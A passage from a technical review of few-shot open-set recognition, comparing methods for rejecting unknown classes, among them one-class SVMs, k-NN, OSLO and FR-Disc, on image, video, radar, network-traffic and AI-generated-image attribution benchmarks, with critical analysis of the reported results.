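| SimpleShot | 65.0 | 70.6 | 69.8 | 77.4 |
| OpenMax | 71.3 | 77.4 | 72.4 | 77.9 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) flags queries that deviate from the main directions in which the support examples vary. Isolation forest splits the data at random and flags a point as an outlier if only a few splits separate it from the rest. SimpleShot, a nearest-prototype classifier, here rejects queries whose highest softmax probability is low.

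With one shot, the one-class SVM was 1.2 points below k-NN on mini-ImageNet and 2.8 points below it on tiered-ImageNet, and it beat PCA, isolation forest and SimpleShot on both. With five shots, every other method in the table gained between 5 and 8 points. The SVM lost 1.2 points on mini-ImageNet and did not improve on tiered-ImageNet, so even SimpleShot overtook it.

The small loss may be due to chance. In an earlier version of the study, *Model-Agnostic Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition*, Boudiaf, Bennequin and colleagues (2022) reported an AUROC of 69.3% on mini-ImageNet with either number of shots, and a fall from 71.7% to 70.9% on tiered-ImageNet with more shots. The SVM consistently failed to improve with more examples.

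None of these methods would be much use on its own. To catch 90% of the unknowns on mini-ImageNet with five shots, k-NN would have to reject about 56% of the known queries, and the one-class SVM about 62%. These figures follow from the reported precision at 90% recall. Classification is much easier, and SimpleShot labelled 81.7% of the known queries correctly in the same tasks.

### Why more examples did not help the SVM

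Boudiaf and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the task may lead more advanced detectors, such as the one-class SVM and isolation forest, to overfit the few examples available. This explanation fits isolation forest, which did badly with one shot and improved with five, but it fits the SVM less well, because more examples usually reduce overfitting. However, a one-class SVM has one weight per training example, so adding examples also adds weights. With one shot per class, the five examples are probably about equally far apart, so they get similar weights at almost any setting. With 25 examples, the solver can more easily concentrate weight on unusual photographs.

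Another possible explanation is that a single SVM covered all five classes. The paper does not state this, but it reports no classification accuracy for the SVM or the other detectors, which suggests that they ignored the class labels. A single boundary around all the classes tends to accept unknowns that lie between them, because the SVM averages a query's similarity over every class. Extra examples make these averages less noisy, but some unknowns may still score higher than queries from known classes. A nearest-neighbour rule gains more from extra examples, because the closest of five buffaloes is usually more similar to a new buffalo than one picked at random.

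An experiment with only one known class supports this second explanation. In *One-Class Meta-Learning*, Kozerawski and Turk (2021) fitted a one-class SVM to single classes from mini-ImageNet, so there were no gaps between classes to fill. The SVM's AUROC rose from 0.702 with one shot to 0.746 with five. A cut-off on the distance to the prototype did about as well, with 0.706 and 0.742. The encoder was different, though, so this is only indirect evidence about the five-class result.

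The default boundary performed badly in the same experiment. With one shot, the SVM's accuracy was exactly 50% and its F-measure was zero, as expected if it rejected every query. With five shots, its accuracy was 51.2% and its F-measure was 0.053, which implies that it accepted only about 3% of the known queries. These results agree with the derivations for a single example and for five equidistant ones.

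Two other measures from the five-class comparison count against gap-filling as the whole explanation. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends heavily on the queries ranked as most foreign. On mini-ImageNet, the SVM's AUPR fell from 69.7% with one shot to 65.6% with five, so more known queries must have ranked among the most foreign. Precision at the threshold that catches 90% of unknowns, which depends on the familiar end of the ranking, rose from 57.4% to 59.2%. The same pattern appears on tiered-ImageNet and in the 2022 results. Gap-filling should hurt performance at the familiar end, where the SVM improved slightly. Overfitting fits these results better, because an SVM that put too much weight on unusual support examples could make ordinary members of a class look foreign.

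The SVM's settings may also have affected the result. The paper doesn't give its values of ν or γ. According to the notes for the paper's code, *few shot open set*, the program uses a method's one-shot settings for any number of shots if no others are available. If that happened here, the search for settings was a poor way to choose ν, because values below 0.2 are equivalent with five training examples but not with 25.

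The code takes its detectors from PyOD, a Python library for outlier detection. JuliaAI's *OCSVMDetector*, an interface to that library, lists the same default ν and γ as older versions of scikit-learn. The default γ is so small that a pooled SVM would in effect compare each query with a single prototype for all five classes. The grid search may have found a larger γ, which would bring the SVM closer to k-NN. Without the selected value, it is hard to tell how much γ contributes to the gap between the two methods.

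A fairer test would fit both a pooled SVM and one SVM per class to the same tasks, with γ chosen separately for each number of shots. It should also include ν = 1, which makes all the weights equal. If the pooled SVM still failed to improve at ν = 1, concentrated weights could not be the reason.

### How well the encoder separates new classes

In the 2022 version of their study, Boudiaf and colleagues introduced the Mean Imposture Factor (MIF), which measures how well an encoder separates classes. For a given class and an image from outside it, the imposture factor is the share of the class's own images that lie further from the class mean than the outside image does. The MIF is the average of this share over all outside images and all classes.

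Suppose five buffaloes lie at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the buffalo mean, a zebra at 3.5 and a giraffe at 6. Two of the five buffaloes are further from the mean than the zebra, so the zebra's imposture factor is 40%. None is further than the giraffe, so the giraffe's factor is zero. The average, 20%, equals one minus the AUROC of a detector that rejects animals by their distance from the buffalo mean.

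| Images tested | Encoder | MIF for base classes, % | MIF for new classes, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet | ResNet-12 | 0.89 | 5.56 |
| mini-ImageNet | WideResNet | 1.03 | 7.36 |
| tiered-ImageNet | ResNet-12 | 0.78 | 4.39 |
| tiered-ImageNet | WideResNet | 0.81 | 5.18 |
| ImageNet (base), aircraft (new) | Vision transformer | 0.09 | 18.08 |
| ImageNet (base), aircraft (new) | ResNet-50 | 0.29 | 21.58 |
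| ImageNet (base), aircraft (new) | MLP-Mixer | 0.31 | 17.27 |

On mini-ImageNet and tiered-ImageNet, the MIF is about six or seven times higher for new classes than for base classes. Memorised images do not explain the difference, because the base-class figures come from images that the encoders had not trained on. The increase is far larger for aircraft, but different models of aircraft also look alike, so those figures reflect both an unfamiliar subject and the difficulty of telling similar classes apart.

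Poor separation is only part of the difficulty. A MIF of 5.56% corresponds to an AUROC of 94.4%, but k-NN reached only 76.2% on mini-ImageNet with five shots. The MIF uses class means computed from whole datasets and compares each outsider with one class at a time. A few-shot system has only five examples per class, and an unknown could resemble any of five classes.

When both problems are severe, rejection is little better than chance. With a ResNet-12 trained on tiered-ImageNet, k-NN had an AUROC of 56.2% on aircraft tasks with one shot and 59.1% with five.

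### Methods that train for rejection

If ordinary training leaves new classes poorly separated, one remedy is to train the encoder on the open-set task itself. *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called PEELER, which trains the encoder on thousands of small tasks, or episodes. Each episode draws ten classes from the training data and treats five as known and five as unknown. The encoder learns to classify the known queries and to give the unknown ones nearly equal probabilities for all five known classes. Because the classes change between episodes, the encoder cannot memorise which ones to reject.

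PEELER also replaces Euclidean distance with a Mahalanobis distance that has a separate variance for each class and dimension. Variance can't be estimated from one example, so a second network, trained on other classes, predicts the inverse variances from the support images. Without the training on unknowns, this distance barely changed the AUROC of a prototype classifier, which went from 58.9% to 58.7% with one shot and from 66.0% to 66.5% with five. The full method reached 61.7% and 69.9%.

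Liu and colleagues also tried tasks with ten known classes instead of five. With one example per class, accuracy fell from 58.3% to 41.9%, as expected, but AUROC rose from 61.7% to 75.0%. The rise is surprising because an unknown has twice as many classes to resemble. They suggest that tasks with more varied classes are more robust to unknowns. Results from five-class tasks may therefore not apply to systems with more classes.

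Two later methods build on prototypes. SnaTCHer uses a network that adjusts the class prototypes to one another. It replaces the prototype closest to the query with the query itself and measures how much the adjusted set changes. A large change suggests that the query belongs to an unknown class. TANE uses attention to generate an additional, negative prototype for everything outside the known classes.

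The table below compares these methods with k-NN, which needs no special training, and with OSLO, the method Boudiaf and colleagues propose. They took the PEELER and TANE figures from earlier papers.

| AUROC, % | mini-ImageNet, 1 shot | mini-ImageNet, 5 shots | tiered-ImageNet, 1 shot | tiered-ImageNet, 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 70.9 | 76.2 | 74.0 | 80.2 |
| PEELER | 60.6 | 67.4 | 65.2 | 73.3 |
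| SnaTCHer | 70.1 | 76.6 | 74.0 | 81.9 |
| TANE | 72.4 | 79.9 | 73.5 | 81.5 |
| OSLO | 74.9 | 82.6 | 79.1 | 86.9 |

SnaTCHer does about as well as k-NN, and TANE outperforms k-NN by at most 3.6 points. That is a small gain for training an encoder specially, especially since the user would have to repeat the training to adopt a better encoder.

Kozerawski and Turk instead trained models to learn where the boundary should be. Their Meta-BCE method learns a separate set of features and a single distance threshold from many practice classes, then applies that threshold to new classes. Their other method, One-Class Meta-Learning (OCML), trains a network to turn a class's prototype into the weights of a classifier for that class. Both methods get information about thresholds from other classes because five examples can't provide it.

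With a single known class and five shots, Meta-BCE got 77.4% of its decisions right, compared with 51.2% for the one-class SVM at its default boundary. OCML was better with one shot, at 68.1%.

The results were more mixed with five known classes, where the system combines five one-class models. Kozerawski and Turk added Meta-BCE to FEAT, a few-shot classifier, with a ResNet-18 encoder and five shots. The average of the accuracies on known and unknown queries rose from 63.9% with a simple threshold to 73.3%. But AUROC fell from 0.727 to 0.667, which means that Meta-BCE set a better threshold even though its scores separated known from unknown queries less well. Their claim that the combination outperforms existing methods on every measure is therefore too strong, although both measures did improve with a smaller encoder.

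### Learning from the queries together

The methods described so far judge each query separately. A transductive method uses all the queries in a task together as extra, unlabelled data. In a wildlife survey, for example, if several of a night's pictures resemble the one labelled buffalo, they can help show what buffaloes look like.

Most transductive classifiers assume that every query belongs to a known class, so they also pull the prototypes towards unknown queries, which can make the prototypes less accurate. One of them, LaplacianShot, labelled 70.6% of known queries correctly on mini-ImageNet with one example per class, compared with 65.9% for SimpleShot, but its AUROC for detecting unknown queries was only 53.1%, close to chance.

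OSLO (Open-Set Likelihood Optimization) gives each query i an inlierness score ξᵢ between 0 and 1, which says how likely it is to belong to any known class. It also keeps a set of class probabilities zᵢₖ and a prototype μₖ for each class k. The likelihood pᵢₖ of query i under class k falls with its squared distance from the prototype. OSLO then repeats three steps:

1. Update the inlierness, ξᵢ = σ((1/λ_ξ) Σₖ zᵢₖ log pᵢₖ), where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A query that fits its likely classes well gets a high score.
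2. Update the class probabilities, making zᵢₖ proportional to pᵢₖ raised to the power ξᵢ/λ_z. A query with a low inlierness gets nearly equal probabilities for all classes.
3. Update each prototype to the average of all support and query embeddings, weighted by ξᵢzᵢₖ, then scale it to length 1.

The settings λ_ξ and λ_z control how gradual the scores are. Support examples always keep an inlierness of 1 and their true labels.

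A two-dimensional example shows how inlierness affects the third step. Suppose there are two classes, and the only labelled buffalo is at (1, 0). A new buffalo at (0.8, 0.6) has an inlierness of 0.9 and a buffalo probability of 1. A zebra at (0, 1) has an inlierness of 0.1 and a buffalo probability of 0.5. The weights are 1, 0.9 and 0.05, and the weighted average is (0.88, 0.30), which has a cosine of 0.32 with the zebra. Without inlierness, the weights would be 1, 1 and 0.5, and the weighted average would be (0.72, 0.44), which has a cosine of 0.52 with the zebra.

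Boudiaf and colleagues measured this effect on one-shot mini-ImageNet tasks. AUROC was 71.8% after only the first update of the inlierness and 74.9% after the full procedure, but leaving the inlierness out of the other two steps lowered it to 65.0%. The full procedure also improved accuracy on the known classes from 66.6% to 71.7%. OSLO works with a frozen encoder, and it kept its advantage over k-NN with ten larger encoders on one-shot tasks with species of fungi.

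OSLO's advantage depends on having enough queries. With one query from each known class and five from unknown classes, it did little better than k-NN with SimpleShot. It would therefore not help a camera that must classify each picture immediately.

The standard tasks also suit OSLO because the unknown queries come from only five classes, with 15 images from each, so they can form clusters that a transductive method may exploit. When the unknowns came from all the remaining test classes, OSLO rejected them less well, although it was still the best method tested. Half of the queries in every batch were unknown, so these results provide little evidence of how OSLO would perform on images from a real camera, which might record 500 zebras and three buffaloes in one night.

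The 2022 version proposed another transductive method, OSTIM, which adds an "unknown" logit equal to minus the average of the class logits. A query with a similarity of −0.2 to all five prototypes gets an unknown logit of 0.2, the highest of the six, so the method rejects it. OSTIM had an AUROC of 83.8% on mini-ImageNet with five shots, similar to OSLO's. Replacing the calculated logit with a separate learned prototype for unknowns reduced the AUPR on one-shot tiered-ImageNet tasks from 78.7% to 71.1%. *EOL* (Ochal, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more recent transductive method that also works on the logits for outliers.

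### Few-shot action recognition

Learned prototypes for unknowns have also caused problems in video. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (March 2026) compares four rejection techniques on five human-action datasets. Its two models, SAFSAR and STRM, train on episodes, so their encoders are not frozen, and the benchmark does not include a one-class SVM.

The simplest technique rejects a video if its highest logit or softmax probability is low. Another, like PEELER, trains the model to spread its probabilities evenly over the known classes when an action is unknown. The "garbage class" technique learns one prototype for all unknowns. The last, the Feature-Residual Discriminator (FR-Disc), subtracts the features of the closest known class from those of the query and passes the difference to a small network trained to tell known from unknown queries.

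The next table gives results for SAFSAR, the stronger model.

| AUROC, % | Highest logit, 1 shot | Highest logit, 5 shots | FR-Disc, 1 shot | FR-Disc, 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving48 (dives) | 68.5 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 76.6 |
| SSv2 (handling objects) | 70.4 | 77.1 | 72.2 | 81.6 |
| NTURGBD (daily actions) | 87.8 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 94.3 |
| HMDB51 (general actions) | 70.8 | 81.8 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
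| UCF101 (general actions) | 94.6 | 98.0 | 95.2 | 98.9 |

FR-Disc beat the highest logit on every dataset, by up to about 7 points. The garbage class was unreliable. On UCF101 with five shots, it cut SAFSAR's AUROC from 98.0% to 81.9%. The study suggests that the learned prototype memorised the scenes in the training videos and so failed to represent unknown actions in general.

More examples helped SAFSAR with every technique on every dataset. It is therefore unusual that the one-class SVM did not improve in the image benchmark, although trained video models are very different from an SVM on frozen embeddings.

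The fixed threshold of 0.5 again worked poorly. With STRM on UCF101, the softmax score had an AUROC of 86.8%, but only 51.2% of its decisions to accept or reject were correct, which is close to chance. FR-Disc raised the AUROC to 93.6% and the share of correct decisions to 63.5%, though a better threshold could raise that share further.

The study also reports that accuracy on known actions correlates strongly with the ability to reject unknown ones, with coefficients from 0.84 to 0.99. But each coefficient comes from one model tested on five datasets, so the correlation may show only that some datasets are easier for both tasks. It does not establish that a more accurate model would reject better on the same data, which is what Vaze and colleagues claimed about image classifiers.

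### What newer encoders change

The main encoders in the 2023 comparison are now old. ResNet-12 is a small network, and for mini-ImageNet it was trained on only 64 classes. Tests on newer encoders suggest that replacing it could affect results more than the choice between k-NN and a one-class SVM, which differed by 8 or 9 points with five examples per class.

*Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) used one normal example to look for defects in manufactured objects. With the same detection method, AUROC was 73.1% for a WideResNet, 79.0% for CLIP, 87.8% for SigLIP, 95.2% for DINOv2 and 96.1% for DINOv3, so the choice of encoder made a difference of up to 23 points. These figures cannot be compared directly with those for mini-ImageNet, because detecting a defect in a known object is a different problem from detecting an unknown class.

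*Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) comes closer to open-set recognition. It tested how well 13 frozen encoders distinguish nearly identical objects. With a margin score for rejection, DINOv2 had an AUROC of 0.927 and the smallest CLIP model had 0.852. DINOv2 was also more accurate at identifying the objects (93.1% compared with 82.9%).

In *Open Horizons*, CLIP also outperformed the convolutional networks on the area under the OSCR curve, scoring about 0.83, compared with about 0.59 for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.50 for ResNet-50. The same doubt about the convolutional embeddings applies to these results.

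These results were obtained with other rejection rules, so they do not show whether a one-class SVM would still perform worse than k-NN on DINOv2 or DINOv3 embeddings. A better encoder would probably help both methods. If it made each class more compact, a new buffalo would be more similar to its five support examples and an unknown would be easier to reject.

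## Studies in security, forensics and sensing

Applied studies test rejection on data very different from benchmark photographs, such as radar echoes, network traffic and the faint traces that a camera or an image generator leaves in a picture. Most have far more than five examples per class, and many train their own encoder, so they are more informative about rejection rules in general than about few-shot use. Only a few include a one-class SVM.

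### One-class SVMs on radar, network and camera data

A drone's spinning rotors shift the frequency of the radio waves that bounce off them, an effect called micro-Doppler. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, simulated such echoes for four multi-rotor drones, a fixed-wing drone and a bird. They trained a small convolutional network on the known targets and fitted a single one-class SVM to its 128-dimensional features. They also compared two image generators for enlarging the training set, an ordinary one and one constrained by the physics of rotor motion.

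| Unknown targets | Generator of extra training data | Accuracy on known targets, % | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing drone | ordinary | 72.5 | 0.471 |
| Racing drone | physics-informed | 93.9 | 0.245 |
| Racing drone, six-rotor drone | ordinary | 75.1 | 0.630 |
| Racing drone, six-rotor drone | physics-informed | 93.0 | 0.489 |
| Racing drone, six-rotor drone, fixed-wing drone | ordinary | 91.8 | 0.301 |
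| Racing drone, six-rotor drone, fixed-wing drone | physics-informed | 97.3 | 0.564 |

Four of the six AUROCs are below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, and the other two are not good either. In two of the three pairs, the network that is more accurate on the known targets has the lower AUROC, whereas Vaze and colleagues found that more accurate image classifiers tended to have higher AUROCs.

For the case with two unknown drones, Kulhandjian and Aslanyan attribute the physics-informed network's lower AUROC to "tighter one-class SVM boundaries". This explanation can't be right if a tighter boundary means a stricter threshold, because moving the threshold does not change the AUROC. An AUROC of 0.245 means the racing drone was scored as more familiar than a random known target in about three out of four comparisons.

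Reversing the score would raise that figure to 0.755, but it would also lower the 0.630 and the 0.564 below chance, so a sign error does not explain the whole table. The racing drone is also physically unlike the known targets, since its blades pass a given point 360 to 500 times a second, compared with at most 330 for any of the others. The pooled boundary may be the cause, because it can favour unknowns that lie between the known classes. Fitting one SVM per target to the same features would test this.

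The differences between the two generators may also be mostly noise. In a separate experiment with the same two unknown drones, their order reversed, with an AUROC of 0.557 for the physics-informed generator and 0.455 for the ordinary one. The study reports one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs.

Kulhandjian and Aslanyan put more weight on a later step, which clusters the rejected echoes by drone type. They measure it with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random grouping and 1 for perfect grouping. With two unknown drones, the physics-informed network scored 0.921 and the ordinary one 0.066. But this clustering is useful only if the system first detects that the drones are unknown, and its AUROC of 0.489 is about chance level. In the separate experiment, training without any generated data gave an index of 0.970, so the physics-informed generator only preserved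 an ability that was already there.

Intrusion detection is closer to the frozen-embedding setting. In *NetVAD*, Fürst, Levi and Steindl (2026) built a detector of the same name on frozen embeddings from netFound, a transformer pre-trained on network traffic. The detector learns to reconstruct the embeddings of harmless traffic and flags a flow (the packets exchanged in one connection) if the reconstruction error is high. They compared it with a one-class SVM and an isolation forest on ToN-IoT and IoT-23, two collections of attacks on internet-connected devices. The next table gives the macro-F1, the average of the F-measures for the kinds of attack.

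| Detector | Input | ToN-IoT, macro-F1, % | IoT-23, macro-F1, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | flow statistics | 45.8 | 0.18 |
| One-class SVM | frozen embeddings | 61.2 | 33.9 |
| Isolation forest | flow features | 88.9 | 17.5 |
| Isolation forest | frozen embeddings | 54.0 | 14.0 |
| NetVAD | frozen embeddings | 95.9 | 47.6 |

The embeddings helped the SVM on both datasets, but the size of the gain on IoT-23 is uncertain. The macro-F1 of 0.18% is so low that it may be a misprint for 0.18 (18%), which would be close to the isolation forest's result.

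In Fürst and colleagues' experiments on frozen embeddings, the one-class SVM outperformed the isolation forest on both datasets, even though the SVM trained on a sample of 25,000 flows to keep the computation manageable. They chose the forest as their main baseline because the SVM's performance was "substantially lower", but this is true only on ToN-IoT, and only when the forest uses the original flow features. The forest performed worse on embeddings than on those features, so the results do not support a general ranking of the two methods.

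Unlike AUROC, macro-F1 also depends on the threshold, so a low score could mean that the SVM ranked attacks badly or that it ranked them well but put the boundary in the wrong place. NetVAD had an advantage here because its threshold came from a calibration set that included 2,000 labelled attack flows.

An older comparison shows how much a badly placed boundary can worsen results. In 2019, Mendes Júnior and colleagues tried to identify which of 18 known camera models took a picture, and to reject pictures from other models. The pictures from unknown models came from two separate collections, one covering more than 250 models. They tested 12 classifiers, including the PI-SVM and the W-SVM, with several sets of features and searched for good settings. The table shows the best result for five of the classifiers.

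| Classifier | Knowns labelled correctly, % | Unknowns rejected, % | Average, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-SVM | 86.4 | 79.0 | 82.7 |
| Nearest class mean, by cosine | 85.3 | 61.5 | 73.4 |
| One-class SVM for each camera model | 38.7 | 96.1 | 67.4 |
| Pooled one-class SVM, then a classifier | 38.4 | 79.2 | 58.8 |
| W-SVM | 2.9 | 98.7 | 50.8 |

The one-class SVM rejected nearly all the unknowns but labelled only 39% of the knowns correctly. It ranked first of the 12 on detection accuracy, with 84.7%. This measure is based only on whether the classifier accepted the knowns and rejected the unknowns, so wrong labels don't lower it.

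That first place means little, because rejecting every picture would have scored 79.3%. A classifier that accepted every picture got a detection accuracy of 20.7%, so only about a fifth of the test pictures came from known cameras. The one-class SVM's main fault was that its boundary was far too tight. The same figures imply that it accepted only about 41% of the known pictures. It labelled 39% of all known pictures correctly, so it was right about nearly all the known pictures it accepted.

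A single SVM trained on all the known camera models did worse than separate SVMs for each model. It labelled about the same share of knowns correctly but accepted 21% of the unknowns, compared with 4%. Mendes Júnior and colleagues attribute this to treating all the known classes as a single class, because some of the space between them may belong to unknowns. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the best pooled result used hand-designed features and the best separate one used features from a neural network.

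They also trained ordinary binary classifiers to separate the 18 known models from a few others that stood in for unknowns. One of these classifiers rejected none of the real unknowns and another rejected 0.2%. The PI-SVM used the same stand-ins only to choose its settings and rejected 71%. Stand-in unknowns can therefore help tune a boundary around the known classes, but a classifier trained to recognize them may fail to reject other unknowns.

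### Four rules on one traffic embedding

Network operators often want to know which application produced an encrypted flow, and the sizes, directions and timing of its packets provide clues. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, trained a neural network that turns these clues into a 256-dimensional embedding. For their rejection experiment, they used recordings of 15 applications on a commercial 5G network and held out three: Microsoft Teams, the game Teamfight Tactics and the game-streaming service GeForce Now.

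They then froze the embedding and applied four rejection rules to 25,350 known and 7,509 unknown flows. Because every rule used the same embedding, differences in the results come from the rules. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 15 runs.

| Rejection rule | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.855 ± 0.058 | 0.559 ± 0.107 |
| Energy | 0.896 ± 0.046 | 0.361 ± 0.118 |
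| Cosine to the nearest prototype | 0.929 ± 0.023 | 0.359 ± 0.116 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.935 ± 0.021 | 0.328 ± 0.104 |

Softmax probability is clearly the weakest rule. This agrees with the results on large image encoders, where distance-based scores generally did better than softmax confidence. Mahalanobis distance has the best averages, but Sharma and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between it and the prototype rule.

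Sharma and colleagues conclude that distance-based rejection substantially outperforms softmax thresholding, but much of the improvement does not require a distance. The energy score, which is computed from logits, accepts 36.1% of unknowns at the 95% threshold, compared with 35.9% for the prototype rule. Energy has a lower AUROC, so it does worse at other thresholds, which matters if the operator can tolerate more or fewer false rejections than 5%.

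They also say that the prototype rule accepts about half as many unknowns as softmax probability, based on rates of 34% and 61%. In the 15-run table, the rates are 36% and 56%, so the prototype rule accepts nearly two-thirds as many, which is a smaller but still useful improvement.

### Does separating the known classes help?

Sharma and colleagues had expected the prototype rule to do well because they trained the embedding with several metric-learning objectives, which pull flows from the same application together and push flows from different applications apart. Before running the test, they wrote that this explanation would be refuted if the prototype rule still beat softmax probability after they removed all of these objectives.

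Without the special training, the prototype rule still outperformed softmax probability. Its AUROC rose from 0.919 to 0.949, and the share of unknowns accepted at the 95% threshold fell from 34.1% to 25.2%, so the training seems to have made rejection harder.

To find out why, they measured class separation in five versions of the embedding, defined as the average cosine similarity between flows of the same class minus the average between flows of different classes. Class separation had a correlation of −0.88 with AUROC, so the versions with the most clearly separated classes tended to be worst at rejecting unknowns.

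They suggest a geometric reason. Normalised embeddings lie on a sphere, and spreading the known classes over more of it leaves less empty space for unknowns. In two dimensions, suppose three prototypes lie on a circle at 0°, 20° and 40°, and the system accepts anything within 30° of a prototype. It accepts the arc from −30° to 70°, which is 28% of the circle. If training moves the prototypes to 0°, 120° and 240°, the system accepts three arcs that cover 50% of the circle, so an unknown at a random angle is almost twice as likely to be accepted.

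The example assumes a fixed cut-off of 30°, but metric learning also makes each class more compact, which allows a stricter cut-off. If training reduced the necessary cut-off to 15°, the three arcs would cover 25% of the circle and rejection would improve slightly. The effect of metric learning therefore depends on whether it spreads the classes out more than it tightens them. The separation measure combines these two changes, so it can't show which one caused the result.

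The correlation also rests on only five versions. With so few points, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.88 runs from about −0.99 to 0.01, which just includes zero. Sharma and colleagues report p-values of about 0.05 to 0.08 for their correlations and warn that the versions differ in more than separation. The correlation is a reason to test metric learning before using it for rejection, but not to avoid it altogether.

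### When unknowns are rare

In the traffic experiment, 23% of the test flows were unknown. On a real network, the share may be much lower, and this changes how an operator should treat a rejection. Let π be the share of flows that are unknown, d the share of unknowns that the system rejects and a the share of knowns that it rejects. The share of rejections that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

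Suppose 1% of flows are unknown, and the system rejects 5% of known flows and accepts 36% of unknown ones, as the prototype rule did. Out of 10,000 flows, 100 are unknown, and the system rejects 64 of them. It also rejects 495 of the 9,900 known flows, so only 64 of its 559 rejections, or about one in nine, are correct.

| Share of flows that are unknown | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|
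| 23% (the test set) | 79% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% |

A better score alone would not make most rejections correct. Even if the system rejected all 100 unknowns, its 5% false-rejection rate would still make it reject 495 knowns, so only one rejection in six would be correct. For half of the rejections to be correct with d still at 64%, the false-rejection rate would have to fall to about 0.65%, but a threshold that loose would also accept more unknowns. A conformal guarantee at that level would need more than 150 calibration examples, far more than a 5-way 5-shot task provides.

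The same calculation applies to intrusion detection. On ToN-IoT, NetVAD's precision was 99.9%, even though it flagged 5% of harmless flows. This is possible only because the test set contained dozens of attack flows for every harmless one. If attacks made up 1% of the traffic and the detector's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 16%.

These shares of unknown traffic are assumed rather than measured. Researchers often choose the proportions of a test set for convenience. For a second dataset, Sharma and colleagues sampled the same number of flows from each category every day, and they state that their work can't be used to infer real base rates. An operator would have to estimate the share of unknowns on their own network, for example by checking a random sample of flows by hand.

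### Tracing images to their generators

Investigators may want to know which AI model produced an image. New models keep appearing, so an attribution system has to reject images from models missing from its training data. Two recent studies both used the WILD dataset, which contains synthetic faces from ten known and ten unknown generators.

In *Face-trace*, Infantino, Schiavella and Amerini (2026) embedded face images with a frozen I-JEPA encoder, which had learned by predicting hidden parts of images, and trained a small classifier on the embeddings. The classifier identified the correct known generator for 96.7% of the images. They then set an energy threshold to reject 5% of images from known generators in validation. On the test images, this threshold rejected 5.5% of those from known generators but only 48% of those from unknown generators. With softmax probability instead of energy,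 they rejected 44% of the images from unknown generators.

Despite an AUROC of 0.886, the system would accept more than half of the unknowns. Classifiers on frozen CLIP and DINOv3 encoders were slightly more accurate on the known generators than the one on I-JEPA, but the study reports rejection results only for I-JEPA. It also tests no distance-based rule.

Infantino and colleagues also tried to group unknown images by generator. Clustering the I-JEPA embeddings directly gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.18. Passing them through layers trained to classify the known generators reduced it to 0.00, which suggests that this training discarded differences useful only for separating unknown generators. Adding descriptors designed to capture fine-grained pixel traces raised the index to 0.87. A general-purpose encoder may represent known generators well enough to tell them apart but represent unknown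 ones poorly.

In *Proto-LeakNet*, Giusti, Guarnera and Battiato (2026) trained an encoder to pick up traces that diffusion models leave in their images. They then estimated the density of the known embeddings with a Parzen window and rejected images whose embeddings fell in low-density regions. Apart from scaling, this density estimate is the same as the score of a one-class SVM with ν = 1.

The main result is an AUROC of 100% and an FPR@95 of zero, but in that setting the encoder combines features by learned attention for known images and by simple averaging for unknown ones. Choosing between these methods requires already knowing which group an image belongs to. The difference in processing can separate the two groups even if the images themselves are not separable.

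When the attention step was applied to every image, the AUROC was 56.6% and the system accepted 92% of unknowns at the 95% threshold. Giusti and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect result comes from a diagnostic setting that nobody could deploy, but they still use it to compare their method with others. The realistic result is far below the 88.6% that energy achieved in Face-trace on the same generators.

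Some of the competing figures in that comparison also look wrong. One network has an AUROC of 99.99% and an FPR@95 of 0.15. If it accepts 15% of unknowns while rejecting 5% of knowns, it ranks all of those unknowns as more familiar than any of those knowns. At least 0.75% of all pairs of a known and an unknown are then in the wrong order, so the AUROC can't exceed 99.25%. Unless the table mixes fractions with percentages, at least one of the two numbers is wrong.

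Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, instead trained a small network directly on patches of 64 × 64 pixels. They used OpenFake, which contains images from 27 generators, and made five draws, each with 17 generators as known and ten as unknown. The network correctly labelled an average of 95.8% of images from known generators. Using softmax confidence, it reached an AUROC of 0.896 and an area under the OSCR curve of 0.875.

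The results behind these averages vary widely between generators. The next table shows how often the system rejected images from some of the unknown generators when the threshold was set to accept 95% of known images.

| Unknown generator | Draws in which it was unknown | Images rejected, % |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 2 | 99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1 | 96 |
| DreamShaper (Stable Diffusion 1.5 family) | 1 | 88 |
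| Midjourney 7 | 2 | 69 |
| SDXL | 3 | 41 |
| EpicRealism (SDXL family) | 2 | 26 |
| Juggernaut (SDXL family) | 2 | 18 |
| Grok 2 | 3 | 13 |
| DALL·E 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Midjourney 6 | 1 | 3 |

Livne and colleagues found rejection hardest for fine-tuned versions of known generators, especially those based on SDXL, an open image model. A fine-tuned version leaves many of the same traces as the original, so the network assigns its images to a known, related generator with high confidence.

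Family resemblance doesn't explain every result. DreamShaper is also a fine-tuned model, and the known generators always included a close relative, but the system rejected 88% of DreamShaper's images. DALL·E 3 and Grok 2 have no relatives in the collection, yet the system accepted nearly all of their images. It was designed to reject 5% of images from known generators, and it rejected an even smaller share of DALL·E 3's.

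Resemblance between generators can also be asymmetric, as the two versions of Midjourney show. When version 7 was known and version 6 was not, the system rejected 3% of version 6's images. When the roles were reversed, it rejected 69% of version 7's images. Some of these figures come from a single draw of known generators, so they may also reflect which other generators were included.

The softmax score may be part of the problem. When Livne and colleagues clustered the network's internal features for ten unknown generators, DALL·E 3's images formed a clearly separate group, so a distance-based rule on those features might reject them more often. The researchers did not test such a rule, and a group separate from the other unknown generators could still lie close to a known one.

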